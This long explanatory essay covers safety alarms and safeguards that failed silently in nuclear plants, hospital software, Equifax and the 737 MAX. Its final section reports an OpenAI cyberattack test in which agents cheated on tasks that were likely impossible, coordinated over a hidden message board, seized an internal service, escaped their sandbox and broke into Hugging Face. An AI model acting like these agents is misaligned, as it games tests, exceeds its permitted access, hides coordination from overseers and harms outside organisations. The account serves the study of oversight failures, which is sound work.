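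The individual scores are more useful than the trends because other people can check them. Since 2024 the NRC has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant for a 30-day review. Before that, it did so only for scores of at least 100 in a million. Plants have an interest in a lower score, but they also know their equipment best. The NRC asks for documents to support any change and gives no credit for equipment or procedures added after the event. For example, if a plant argues that its operators could have used another pump, it has to show that they had a procedure for it at the time, had trained to use it and would have had enough time.

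## Four reactor cases, from first fault to discovery

An auditor has to work with records made for other purposes, and some are much clearer than others. At Salem in New Jersey, an overlooked failure was clear as soon as somebody read a computer printout closely. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the regulator called a test result ambiguous in May 2011 and treated it as evidence of failure in August. The faults at these two plants, and at Oconee in South Carolina and Philippsburg in Germany, lasted from a few days to 28 years.

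### Salem 1: a manual shutdown hides an automatic failure

Automatic shutdown at Salem's Unit 1 depended on two circuit breakers that supplied power to the control rod drives. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage attachment and a shunt attachment. The automatic signal from the reactor protection system went only to the undervoltage attachment. The shunt attachment opened the breaker when an operator shut the reactor down, or "tripped" it, by hand. If both undervoltage attachments stuck, only an operator could open the breakers.

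The breaker attachments did stick. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the possible causes included dirt, corrosion and a lack of lubrication, but the most probable was wear from frequent use. The plant had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. In January 1983 technicians cleaned and lubricated the attachments at Unit 1 but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The work orders described the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality assurance review.

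Each month the plant tested one of the two breakers through its undervoltage attachment, alternating between them. Staff also opened the breakers every week through the shunt attachment, so about nine in ten routine operations did not test the automatic route. These operations may even have damaged it, because the NRC lists vibration from repeated use of the breaker among the possible causes of the failure. On 20 February 1983 both breakers worked properly in real trips.

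On 25 February the protection system sent a trip signal but neither breaker opened, so operators shut the reactor down by hand. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led plant staff to re-examine the computer's printout of recent events. The staff discovered that both breakers had also failed to respond to an automatic signal on 22 February. Nobody had noticed because operators had shut the reactor down by hand that day too.

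The automatic trip was therefore unavailable for three to five days before the second failure, depending on when after 20 February the attachments first stuck. However, the fault looks more like a high probability of sticking on each demand than a part that broke on a particular day, so a start date may not describe it well. After technicians lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, nobody could make those fail again, and the remaining one was damaged before investigators could inspect it. Single breakers at Unit 2 had also failed in a test on 20 August 1982 and in a real trip on 6 January 1983.

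The plant installed new attachments. The manufacturer had tested each one 25 times, and plant staff tested each ten more times after installation. The NRC insisted that a single failure in these tests should disqualify an attachment, however many successes followed. It also had staff measure the force needed to open each breaker. The manufacturer's limit was 31 ounces, and one of the six breakers that consultants measured had needed 38. Testing through the shunt attachment went from weekly to monthly.

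Operators also received new instructions to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the control room instruments showed that the protection system was demanding a trip. Previously they had waited for signs that the automatic trip had failed, such as reactor power staying high. The new practice is safer, but it makes another failure like the one on 22 February easier to miss, because a quick operator will more often shut down the reactor before anyone can see that the automatic trip has failed.

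### The post-trip review

The NRC dealt with this problem in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), usually called Generic Letter 83-28. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor should shut down automatically but doesn't. The NRC sent the letter to every operating reactor in the country on 8 July 1983 and gave plants 120 days to report how far they already complied and what they planned to improve.

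One of its requirements was the post-trip review, in which a plant must understand what caused an unscheduled shutdown and how the safety equipment responded before restarting the reactor. The NRC asked for written procedures and adequate data recording, and expected that some plants would have to change their computers or event recorders.

At Salem, the important question was whether the automatic trip system had worked. A reviewer who asked only why the reactor had tripped on 22 February could have found a good answer and approved the restart. To check the automatic system, the reviewer would have needed to compare when the protection system demanded a trip, when the breakers opened, and when the operator acted. If the breakers had opened only after the operator acted, the automatic trip had failed.

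A review like this makes every unplanned shutdown a test of the whole automatic system, from the sensors to the breakers, and takes little more effort than reading a printout. But it works only if the recorder can separate events that happen close together and someone knows what sequence to expect. It also covers only equipment that was supposed to operate in the shutdown.

The letter also required plants with this type of breaker to connect the automatic signal to the shunt attachment, so that a stuck undervoltage attachment could no longer block a trip by itself. In a supplement to the letter (1992), the NRC withdrew two of the original requirements, on life testing and periodic replacement of the breakers, but left the post-trip review in place.

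### Browns Ferry 1: the valve that was open only on the control panel

Browns Ferry 1 is a boiling water reactor owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Like Cooper, it has a residual heat removal system with two loops. Water from Loop II reaches the reactor through a 24-inch valve that normally stands open. A motor raises and lowers the valve's stem, and a disc at the end of the stem blocks the pipe when the valve is closed.

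In 2010 the disc was found wedged in the closed position and separated from the stem, so the motor could move the stem up and down without opening the pipe. TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) attributes the failure to screw threads that the manufacturer had made too small in the late 1960s. According to TVA, routine tests of a neighbouring valve caused water pressure to build up above the disc and hold it down, so the motor pulled the stem out of the disc when it was run to open the valve.

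The NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding, Notice of Violation* (2011) describes two kinds of routine test that the valve had passed. Every quarter, staff closed and opened the valve and timed its movement using the control room indicator lights. A separate procedure required a visual check that the valve was in the correct position. Both relied on the stem, which moved normally, so neither could show whether the disc was moving with it. The plant also ran flow tests elsewhere in the loop, but these did not check this valve.

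The NRC argued that the industry's test code called for further evidence, such as flow or pressure, when a valve's disc could separate from its stem. TVA replied that watching the lights and the stem satisfied the code and was standard industry practice. After TVA appealed, the NRC independently reviewed the finding. In *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), it acknowledged that its own staff and outside experts disagreed about the code and that the code needed clarification. It upheld the finding on the broader ground that TVA's programmes had failed to ensure that the valve would keep working.

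A third test might have revealed the fault. On 31 October 2008, technicians recorded the current that the valve's motor drew as it moved the stem. Pulling a disc out of its seat takes extra force, which should show up in the current. TVA later concluded that this force was missing, but the test procedure gave no criteria for an acceptable result.

TVA also had a more thorough testing programme for motor-operated valves, but in 2004 it left this valve out. It had classified the valve as "passive" because it was normally open, the position needed for emergency injection. The NRC pointed out that operators also had to close the valve to send water to the containment cooling system after an accident.

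The failure became apparent on 23 October 2010, when operators tried to use Loop II to cool the reactor at the start of a refuelling outage. The lights showed the valve as open, but a pump ran for 110 seconds without any flow reaching the reactor. The operators had Loop I cooling the reactor 16 minutes after the first attempt.

### How long the Browns Ferry valve had been failed

Three dates could mark the start of the failure:

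| Possible start | What happened then | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | Workers reassembled the valve and returned it to service | About 4 years and 4 months |
| 31 October 2008 | The motor test gave a result consistent with a loose disc | 722 days |
| 13 March 2009 | Water last flowed through the valve | 589 days |

TVA argued for an earlier date, although a plant would normally prefer a later one. It said that the disc had already separated by the time of the motor test in 2008, yet water had flowed through the valve in March 2009. TVA concluded that the loose disc must have lifted to let the water through and would have done the same in an accident. It also ran tests that it said showed pressure and vibration would free a wedged disc within seven minutes.

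In May 2011 the NRC rejected both parts of this argument. It called the motor test ambiguous, because another valve whose disc was known to be attached had given a similar result. It also criticised TVA's tests of the wedged disc, in which air hammers shook a model whose parts were not all built to the same scale. The estimate of the longest time needed to free the disc came from a single test. The NRC added that discs had stuck in this way at Browns Ferry in 1974 and 2010, and that neither had come free while the system was running.

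The criticisms of TVA's tests are convincing, but the 2010 event is weak evidence against the seven-minute estimate because the pump ran for less than two minutes. The NRC also weakened its own case in August by describing the 2008 motor test as evidence that the disc had separated, which was the first step in TVA's argument.

Even so, TVA's conclusion doesn't follow. The disc may have been loose but not wedged in March 2009, so that water could lift it easily. The stem may then have jammed it into its seat when operators next closed the valve, either when they finished using the loop on 13 March or during any of about six quarterly tests over the next 19 months. Most plausibly, the disc separated by October 2008 and blocked the pipe sometime after the last successful flow. The NRC counted the violation from 13 March 2009, although the plant's licence allowed only seven days with the loop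 out of service.

Staff might have preserved better evidence if they had left the valve alone. After the failed attempt to start cooling, they moved the stem at least four more times before they took the valve apart, and each closing stroke could have pushed the disc further into its seat. Workers needed hydraulic jacks and heat to remove the disc, but this is weak evidence of how firmly it had been stuck on 23 October.

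The dispute mattered because the plant's fire plan relied on Loop II to cool the reactor if a fire broke out in certain areas containing Loop I equipment. With the valve blocked, operators would have had to abandon their written instructions and improvise. The NRC's analysts found that allowing for the chance that improvising would work cut the estimated risk by a factor of about eight, but the estimate still exceeded 100 in a million. The NRC therefore rated the finding Red, its most serious rating, while TVA had argued for Green.

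TVA repaired the valve and inspected the five similar ones at the site, which were all intact. It strengthened the connection between disc and skirt with structural welds, clarified the criteria for the motor test and began returning the valves to the fuller testing programme. It also restricted when staff could move them, to keep high pressure from building up across the disc. In July 2012 the NRC issued a notice about the same kind of fault, *Motor-operated valve inoperable due to stem-disc separation*, but the valve at LaSalle still failed in a similar way by 2017.

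### Oconee: a backup that had never been suitable

Oconee has three pressurised water reactors. In 1983 its owner, now Duke Energy, added a separate building called the Standby Shutdown Facility, which has its own diesel generator and can keep the reactors stable for 72 hours. Operators would use it only if a fire, flood, tornado or total loss of power disabled the normal and emergency systems.

The facility pumps water into the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The reactor's own cooling water then circulates without pumps, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Electric heaters in a tank called the pressuriser maintain the high pressure this circulation requires. Without the heaters, pressure would fall, steam bubbles would form at the highest points in the pipes, and the circulation could stop.

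The circuit breakers that supplied these heaters were inside the containment building. In a total loss of power, the building's cooling would also stop, and engineers expected the temperature inside to reach 267°F (about 131°C). The breakers had a thermal device that would disconnect the heaters before the air got that hot. According to the NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station* (2011), when the facility was built, nobody checked whether the breakers were suitable for those conditions.

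Lochbaum (2012) writes in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* that plant employees caused the problem by setting the devices to open at too low a temperature, whereas the NRC attributes it to an unsuitable type of breaker. The difference matters for an audit because an incorrect setting might show up in maintenance records, but a breaker working as its manufacturer intended would not.

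Normal operation could not reveal the problem because the breakers would disconnect the heaters only when the containment building was hot. In 2003 the NRC issued a White finding against the plant because the pressurisers were losing more heat than the heaters could replace, and Duke had not adequately corrected this. The work on that finding concerned the same heaters, but evidently nobody asked whether their breakers would withstand the heat.

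Duke's staff identified the breaker problem on 2 June 2011, before any accident had required the facility. By 8 June they had fitted a different type of breaker. They declared the facility usable while more rigorous tests continued, based on an oven test in which samples were heated with no current flowing through them. On 24 June the laboratory reported that three of the four breakers it was testing had tripped before reaching 267°F.

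The oven test had repeated the original mistake on a smaller scale, because the breakers were tested without load. In use, a breaker is heated by its own current as well as by the surrounding air. The manufacturer's manual described the breakers as insensitive to air temperature, but it also warned that they could overheat under load in hot surroundings. The NRC's inspectors faulted Duke for declaring the facility usable on such limited evidence.

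The replacements did better in later tests, and the NRC put their chance of failure at 10 per cent in its *Final Significance Determination of One Yellow Finding and One Green Finding* (2011). Duke eventually replaced the breakers with fuses.

The same document dates the original fault from 1983 to 1 June 2011, about 28 years. The period begins with the facility's installation because no test had ever been done at the right temperature. The facility might still have worked in some emergencies. The heaters were at risk in accidents that made the containment building hot, such as a total loss of power or a turbine building flood caused by an earthquake.

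Operators might also have managed without the heaters by filling the pressuriser completely with water and controlling the pressure with pumps and valves. Duke and the NRC disagreed about how likely this was to work. Duke's computer models gave widely varying predictions, and data from one real event at Oconee only partly resolved the uncertainty. The NRC assigned a confidence of 75 per cent to the predicted safety margin, and its calculation then gave Red for Units 1 and 2 and Yellow for Unit 3. However, the NRC rated all three Yellow, partly because the 75 per cent figure was subjective and strongly affected the result.

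The follow-up inspection shows how hard it can be to finish looking for similar faults. In August 2012 Duke told the NRC that it was ready for inspectors, but the inspectors found two of its reviews incomplete. One covered the design of the whole facility, and the other was a search for breakers elsewhere in the plant that might have to work in high temperatures. According to the NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station* (2012), Duke then supplied the missing documents. Its engineers had sampled 59 safety-related breakers in 20 areas. Where a breaker was not rated for the expected temperature, they reduced its assumed capacity and compared the result with the current it would have to carry. All of those breakers had enough margin.

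The NRC treated the fault as an "old design issue" and left it out of its assessment of the plant's current performance, but still carried out the extra inspection. This seems sensible, since a plant has less reason to search for 28-year-old mistakes if each one counts against the people working there now.

### Philippsburg 2: the same departure at earlier start-ups

Philippsburg 2 is a pressurised water reactor in south-western Germany. Its emergency cooling system relied on tanks of coolant that had to meet certain requirements before the reactor started up. In 2001 the reactor started up even though the tanks did not meet those requirements. A later review found the same problem at earlier start-ups.

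One start-up with unsuitable tanks could be a slip by a particular shift, but the earlier start-ups make that explanation less likely. When it happens repeatedly, auditors should ask whether staff had come to think they could meet the requirement later, or whether their procedure allowed them to proceed without meeting it. Reminding one shift of the rules would not correct either problem.

An auditor would also need to measure the exposure time differently, because the failures at successive start-ups may not form one continuous period. Staff may have corrected the tanks each time after the reactor was running. For each start-up, the auditor would need to find when the reactor entered a state that required the tanks and when the tanks next met the requirements, then add up the intervals. Checking the tanks only on an ordinary day at full power could miss every interval.

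### What an earlier audit could have found

| Case | What revealed the failure | Evidence available earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Salem 1 | A second failure, which led staff to reread the event printout | The same printout, from 22 February |
| Browns Ferry 1 | An attempt to use the loop for ordinary shutdown cooling | The 2008 motor test and earlier disc failures at the site |
| Oconee | Plant staff recognised that the breakers might trip in the heat | The breakers' temperature limits and the expected containment temperature |
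| Philippsburg 2 | Discovery of the tanks' condition in 2001, then a review of earlier start-ups | Any surviving records of the tanks' condition at each start-up |

At Salem, a careful reading of the printout on 22 February would have revealed the failure before the reactor restarted. An audit before that date could not have found a period when Unit 1's automatic trip was unavailable, because the breakers had worked on 20 February. But it could have found warning signs, including two breaker failures at Unit 2 in less than five months and a lack of preventive maintenance. After the near miss, NRC analysts studied whether trend analysis could predict such events. At Salem, even a simple count of failures across both units would have justified a closer look at the breakers.

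The evidence at Browns Ferry was weaker. An auditor who compared the valve's tests with its function would have seen that none of them confirmed that water could pass through it. This gap was more worrying because a disc in the equivalent valve at Unit 2 had come loose and blocked the pipe in 1974, and other valves had since had similar problems. But the 2008 motor test could not have shown whether the valve had failed, since an intact valve had produced a similar result. To find out, the auditor would have had to ask operators to send water through the valve or workers to take it apart.

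Engineers could find the fault at Oconee only by comparing the breakers' temperature limits with the temperature expected in an accident. Test results would not have revealed it because no test had recreated that heat, nor would a post-trip review, because ordinary shutdowns did not use the facility. Engineers could have made the comparison at any time once they had both figures, without waiting for a failure.

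Philippsburg should have been the easiest of the four cases to audit, if the plant had kept dated readings from the tanks. The requirement was already written down, so an auditor could have checked each start-up against it without a computer model or a theory about how the equipment might fail. The review after the 2001 discovery looked back at earlier start-ups, and an auditor could have done the same after any of them.

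## Software alarms that stopped working silently

The breaker attachments at Salem probably wore out from frequent use, whereas software stops working when something changes. An unchanged program will give the same outputs for the same inputs in ten years' time. But a programmer may edit the code, another system may start sending data in a new format, or an administrator may alter a setting. A digital certificate, which computers use to prove their identity to each other, may expire.

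A change like this can disable an alarm at once, without the gradual decline that sometimes gives warning of a mechanical failure. Two copies of one program with the same settings share almost all the failures that changes cause, so the second copy protects against a broken computer but not a bad update.

### Testing after each change

The λ*T*/2 formula assumes that equipment is equally likely to fail on any day. Software's risk of failure is concentrated on days when something changes, so a failure rate per hour describes it badly. But people can count changes, estimate how often a change breaks something, and treat each change as a reason to test.

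Suppose an alarm depends on systems that change 50 times a year, and each change has a 1 in 500 chance of disabling it. The alarm then fails once every 10 years on average. If staff test it every week, a failure lasts half a week on average, so the alarm is unavailable about 0.1% of the time. If they instead run the same test within an hour of each change, the alarm is unavailable about 0.001% of the time, and they run 50 tests a year instead of 52.

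The gain is this large only if staff know about every relevant change, including changes to systems that other people run. They also have to test every alarm that the change could have affected, not just the one they meant to edit. Certificates need separate treatment because they expire without anyone doing anything, but their expiry dates are known in advance, so staff can schedule each renewal and a test after it.

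### Hospital alerts that stopped firing

Many hospitals use software that reads a patient's electronic record and prompts doctors to order a test or reconsider a drug. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions of such software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often makes the thyroid underactive. The software prompted the doctor to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40.

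Adam Wright found the failure by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the software to other researchers. The alert did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day, about 39 months after the code had changed.

A single edit caused the failure, but it was hard to see because it developed slowly. The alert still worked for patients who were already taking amiodarone, because their records kept the old code. It failed only for people who started the drug later, and they did not qualify for an alert until they had taken it for a year. An auditor could therefore date the fault from November 2009 but would find no missed alerts before about November 2010. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

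Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a linear model, adjusted for weekends, to the daily counts from outside the faulty period. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the malfunction, but the software produced only 23,519, a shortfall of 29 per cent. Probably far fewer patients were affected than the 9,774 missing alerts, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

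The discovery led the team to plot the daily counts for all 201 active alerts. The graph for an alert that prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead immediately looked wrong. The alert had abruptly begun firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children.

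Finding the cause took much longer than spotting the gap. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a log, but it contained no changes to this rule since 2006. The team then found a little-known automatic log with several edits from around the right times, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct their order or dates. Finally, they had backup tapes restored from a month before and a month after the alert failed. These revealed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one for the patient's sex and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert could never fire.

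Wright and colleagues suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. In that case, testing would have covered only the intended rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording it. The alert had been faulty for 850 days, and the model gave an estimated 176,708 missing alerts, or about 208 a day. The hospital might never have known about the fault without a later review of the alert counts.

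The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost at once. During one, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy had reminders to order a mammogram and a Pap smear. An upgrade that staff considered low-risk had caused about 860,000 unwanted alerts across the system, which is a reason to also test changes that look safe.

The other failure began when a server restarted and a drug classification service started reporting that no drugs belonged to the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. One alert prompted doctors to prescribe an antiplatelet drug to heart patients who were not taking any, so it began firing for patients who were already taking one. If the alert had instead warned doctors about patients who were taking such a drug, the same fault would have stopped it from firing, and probably nobody would have complained.

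### How common these malfunctions are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. Respondents could name several causes and several means of discovery:

| Survey answer | Respondents out of 29 |
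|---|---|
| Cause: upgrade of the record software | 18 |
| Cause: change to codes or data fields | 18 |
| Cause: somebody accidentally turned a rule on or off | 12 |
| Cause: upgrade of another clinical system | 10 |
| Cause: database corruption or another system's malfunction | 7 |
| Discovery: report from users | 24 |
| Discovery: own use of the system | 14 |
| Discovery: ongoing testing | 9 |
| Discovery: review of performance reports | 6 |

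The sample is small, and people who had experienced a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the 93 per cent figure is weak evidence about hospitals in general. The answers on discovery are biased in a different way, because users notice an absurd alert far more easily than a missing one. Hospitals that rely on user reports will therefore mostly learn about malfunctions that produce absurd alerts. Only two respondents were very confident that their procedures would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

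The Boston data allow a rough estimate of how much of the time alerts were silently faulty. If all 201 alerts ran for the five years in the published graphs, they accumulated about 1,000 alert-years. The amiodarone and lead alerts were faulty for about 5.6 of these, or just over 0.5%. This estimate overstates the effect of the amiodarone fault, since that alert still worked for many patients, but it omits any failure too small for the team to see on a graph.

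A later paper, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found that similar causes recurred across organisations and record systems. They included updated code lists, software upgrades and trouble moving rules between computing environments. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine cases in which the software mishandled how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some of these faults caused false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

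### Finding a broken alert from its count

People can read 201 graphs by eye once, but doing so routinely is tedious. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, therefore evaluated six statistical models for doing it automatically. Most of them search for a changepoint, a date on which the typical number of alerts shifts. Another, ARIMA, predicts each count from recent ones, so a large prediction error serves as a warning. The Seasonal Hybrid Extreme Studentized Deviate model removes regular patterns, such as quiet weekends, and then looks for extreme values.

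The team tested the models on four cases in which alerts had malfunctioned. According to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, a 2023 evaluation of related methods in cancer registries, each model could identify known malfunctions. That is encouraging, but identifying known malfunctions is easier than monitoring hundreds of alerts without knowing which are broken. If a model wrongly flags a healthy alert on one day in a thousand, a hospital with 201 alerts would have to investigate about 73 false alarms a year.

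Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used expert inspection and statistical control limits to check 226 alerts over five years. Their study covers purchased software, which most American hospitals use, whereas the Boston hospital had built its own. They found 21 possible anomalies in 8,300 alert-months, or about one for every 33 years that an alert was in use. Each had to be investigated before it could be called a malfunction, because how often an alert fires can also change for medical reasons.

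Counting alerts exposes a failure sooner when the alarm normally fires often, so the method helps least with alarms that guard against the rarest events. The lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, so a single weekday without any would have been strong evidence of a fault. An alarm that averages one alert a month has about a 5 per cent chance of staying silent for three months even when it works. One that averages an alert a year has the same chance of staying silent for three years.

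Gradual failures are also hard to detect. The amiodarone alert should have fired about 28 times a day, and its shortfall grew over more than two years. A model continually updated with recent data could classify the decline as normal. The clearest change on the graph was the jump in February 2013, after staff had already repaired the alert.

### An expired certificate at Equifax

In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of nearly 150 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains how they did it and why Equifax did not notice.

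Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. Much of the traffic was encrypted, and the device needed a valid certificate to inspect it. When the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. Customers could still use the website, so nothing in normal operation revealed the problem. Blocking the traffic instead would have taken the website down, but somebody would then have investigated.

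The attackers began extracting data on 13 May 2017 through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit records. They found unencrypted passwords that opened 48 other databases, sent about 9,000 queries, and transferred the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), 265 of the queries returned unencrypted personal information.

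On 29 July a network administrator checking the configuration of the company's systems found the expired certificate and replaced it. Inspection resumed, and the administrator soon recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the website offline the next day, ending an attack that had lasted 76 days.

Official accounts differ on how long the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic. GAO, relying largely on interviews with company officials, reports that the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. Adding the 76 days of the attack gives a little over a year. The House committee's staff, who reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents, put the total at 19 months. The different starting points explain only part of the gap. Equifax said it disagreed with many of the committee's factual findings, according to SiliconANGLE (2018),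 but it is not clear whether the duration was one of them.

By either figure, the certificate had expired well before the attackers started taking data, so the explanation of this breach is the same. But the dispute affects how far back an auditor should look for other breaches. Nobody was inspecting the encrypted traffic in those earlier months either, so the lack of alerts then is not evidence that nothing happened.

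The House Oversight Committee counted more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its business. Tech Monitor reports that 67 of the company's web applications could not have produced intrusion alerts for almost two years. An extent-of-condition review would have been easy because every certificate contains its expiry date.

### The 737 MAX alert that depended on an optional extra

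Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, an "AOA Disagree" message should appear on the pilots' display. Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every aircraft. Airlines could also pay for a separate dial showing the angle, but fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft delivered by October 2018 had one.

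The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, reconstructs how the alert came to depend on the dial. In a January 2014 review, Boeing and its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, produced a requirement that linked the two. Collins later asked for clarification, and in November Boeing decided that the alert should work independently of the dial. It did so in the versions that Collins delivered in early 2015.

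In May 2015 Boeing reported a different fault. The alert could appear even when the display showed that a sensor had no valid data, which made comparing the sensors meaningless. On 14 July Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was being shown before it showed the alert. On aircraft without the dial, this check always failed, so the alert could never appear. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the reported fault was gone, and accepted the change on 29 July.

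The retest covered only the problem the change was meant to solve, so it missed the function the change broke. Testing at the Boston hospital had the same limitation. Even a test of the whole alert would have missed the fault if Boeing had run it only on a display with the optional dial.

Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft. It concluded in an internal review that the missing alert did not reduce safety, and postponed the correction until a software update planned for 2020. In October 2017, one employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and its August 2018 manual for the Indonesian airline Lion Air still described a working alert.

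On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. About 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft delivered by then, including this one, had no working alert. Boeing had found the fault after about three months of airline service but told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about it only after the crash. Pilots and airlines remained unaware of it for more than a year after Boeing found it.

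Boeing and Indonesian investigators disagreed about how much the missing alert mattered. In a statement published by ASDNews (2019), Boeing described the alert as supplemental information that had never been considered a safety feature on airliners. The FAA agreed that the alert was not necessary for safety but said it still had to work because it was part of the approved design. The Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence reduced the crew's awareness of what was happening.

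The best argument that the alert might have helped comes from the aircraft's previous flight. Mechanics had just installed a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, more than twice the alert's threshold. The crew regained control and landed safely, but their maintenance report left out important details. A message about the sensor disagreement could have directed mechanics to the faulty sensor. However, the crew had seen other warnings, including airspeed and altitude disagreements, and these did not lead anyone to the faulty part before the next flight.

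### Signals other than the alert itself

A heartbeat, a short message that a working component sends at regular intervals, can help with alarms that fire too rarely for counts to be useful. A second system raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. This works better than a light that comes on when something fails, because a broken light stays dark, as it does when everything is well. Boeing considered such a light for MCAS but rejected it on the grounds that an existing one covered the function. In a 2014 email that the House Transportation Committee obtained, an MCAS failure counted as minor if the crew was warned of it and major if not.

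A simple heartbeat shows only that the sender is running. Equifax's device was still passing traffic, and the hospital's software was still producing other alerts, so both could have sent heartbeats throughout. A better test sends a known case through the whole alarm. For example, the hospital could have kept a record for a fictitious patient who had taken amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test, and checked every day that the alert appeared. The test case has to change along with the real data, though. If staff had created that patient before November 2009, the record would have contained code 40 and the alert would have kept firing for it.

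Auditors can compare an alarm's specification with what is installed without needing the alarm to fire. At the hospital, staff could have checked that every drug code in a rule matched the current code for that drug. Equifax could have checked a list of its certificates for expired ones. Boeing could have checked whether the software on an aircraft without the dial matched its November 2014 decision.

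| Failure | Alert count | Simple heartbeat | Comparison with the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone alert | Slow decline, easy to miss | Would continue | Shows an outdated drug code |
| Lead alert | Falls to zero | Would continue | Shows two unwanted conditions |
| Equifax inspection device | Useful only if alerts were normally frequent | Would probably continue | Shows an expired certificate |
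| 737 MAX alert | Probably too rare to help | Would probably continue | Shows dependence on the optional dial |

Comparing the system with its specification works best in all four cases, but this is partly hindsight, since an auditor who already knows the fault also knows which item to compare. The method also depends on an accurate specification. Between January and November 2014, Boeing's own requirement linked the alert to the dial, so the faulty software would have matched it. The auditor also has to examine the running system instead of its paperwork, because the hospital's edit log would have shown that nobody had touched the lead alert for years.

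## What later reviews of AI developers' records have found

AI developers can record almost everything a model does in training and testing, often including its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In 2026 several developers searched these records and found periods when a safeguard had been missing. In some cases no monitor was running, or staff had switched safeguards off for a test. In another case an alarm worked, but the people who responded let the activity continue. Training mistakes had also put at risk the written reasoning that some monitors depend on.

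### An alert that did not stop the test

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how well its models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running programs. These agents were not supposed to have any contact with the internet or each other.

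Many of the agents were trying to cheat on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93 per cent were among those 198.

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI traces the warnings back to May:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
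| 26 May | Reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the network | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it crashed | Responders found signs of the takeover and shut the service down |
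| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The alarm worked on 27 June, and responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. One likely difficulty is that people expect a hacking test to look like hacking, so they can easily explain away an alert.

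The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers 14 days after that alert. Stopping the June test alone would not have prevented this, because the agents responsible belonged to tests that started in July. OpenAI would also have had to delay new tests until it understood how the agents were communicating and getting out.

By then, the internal team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or why the communication mattered. Their teams dealt with the takeover by removing the shared credentials, blocking the known weakness and rebuilding the service. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July. The repair had closed one route to the internet, but the service had others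 that nobody had found.

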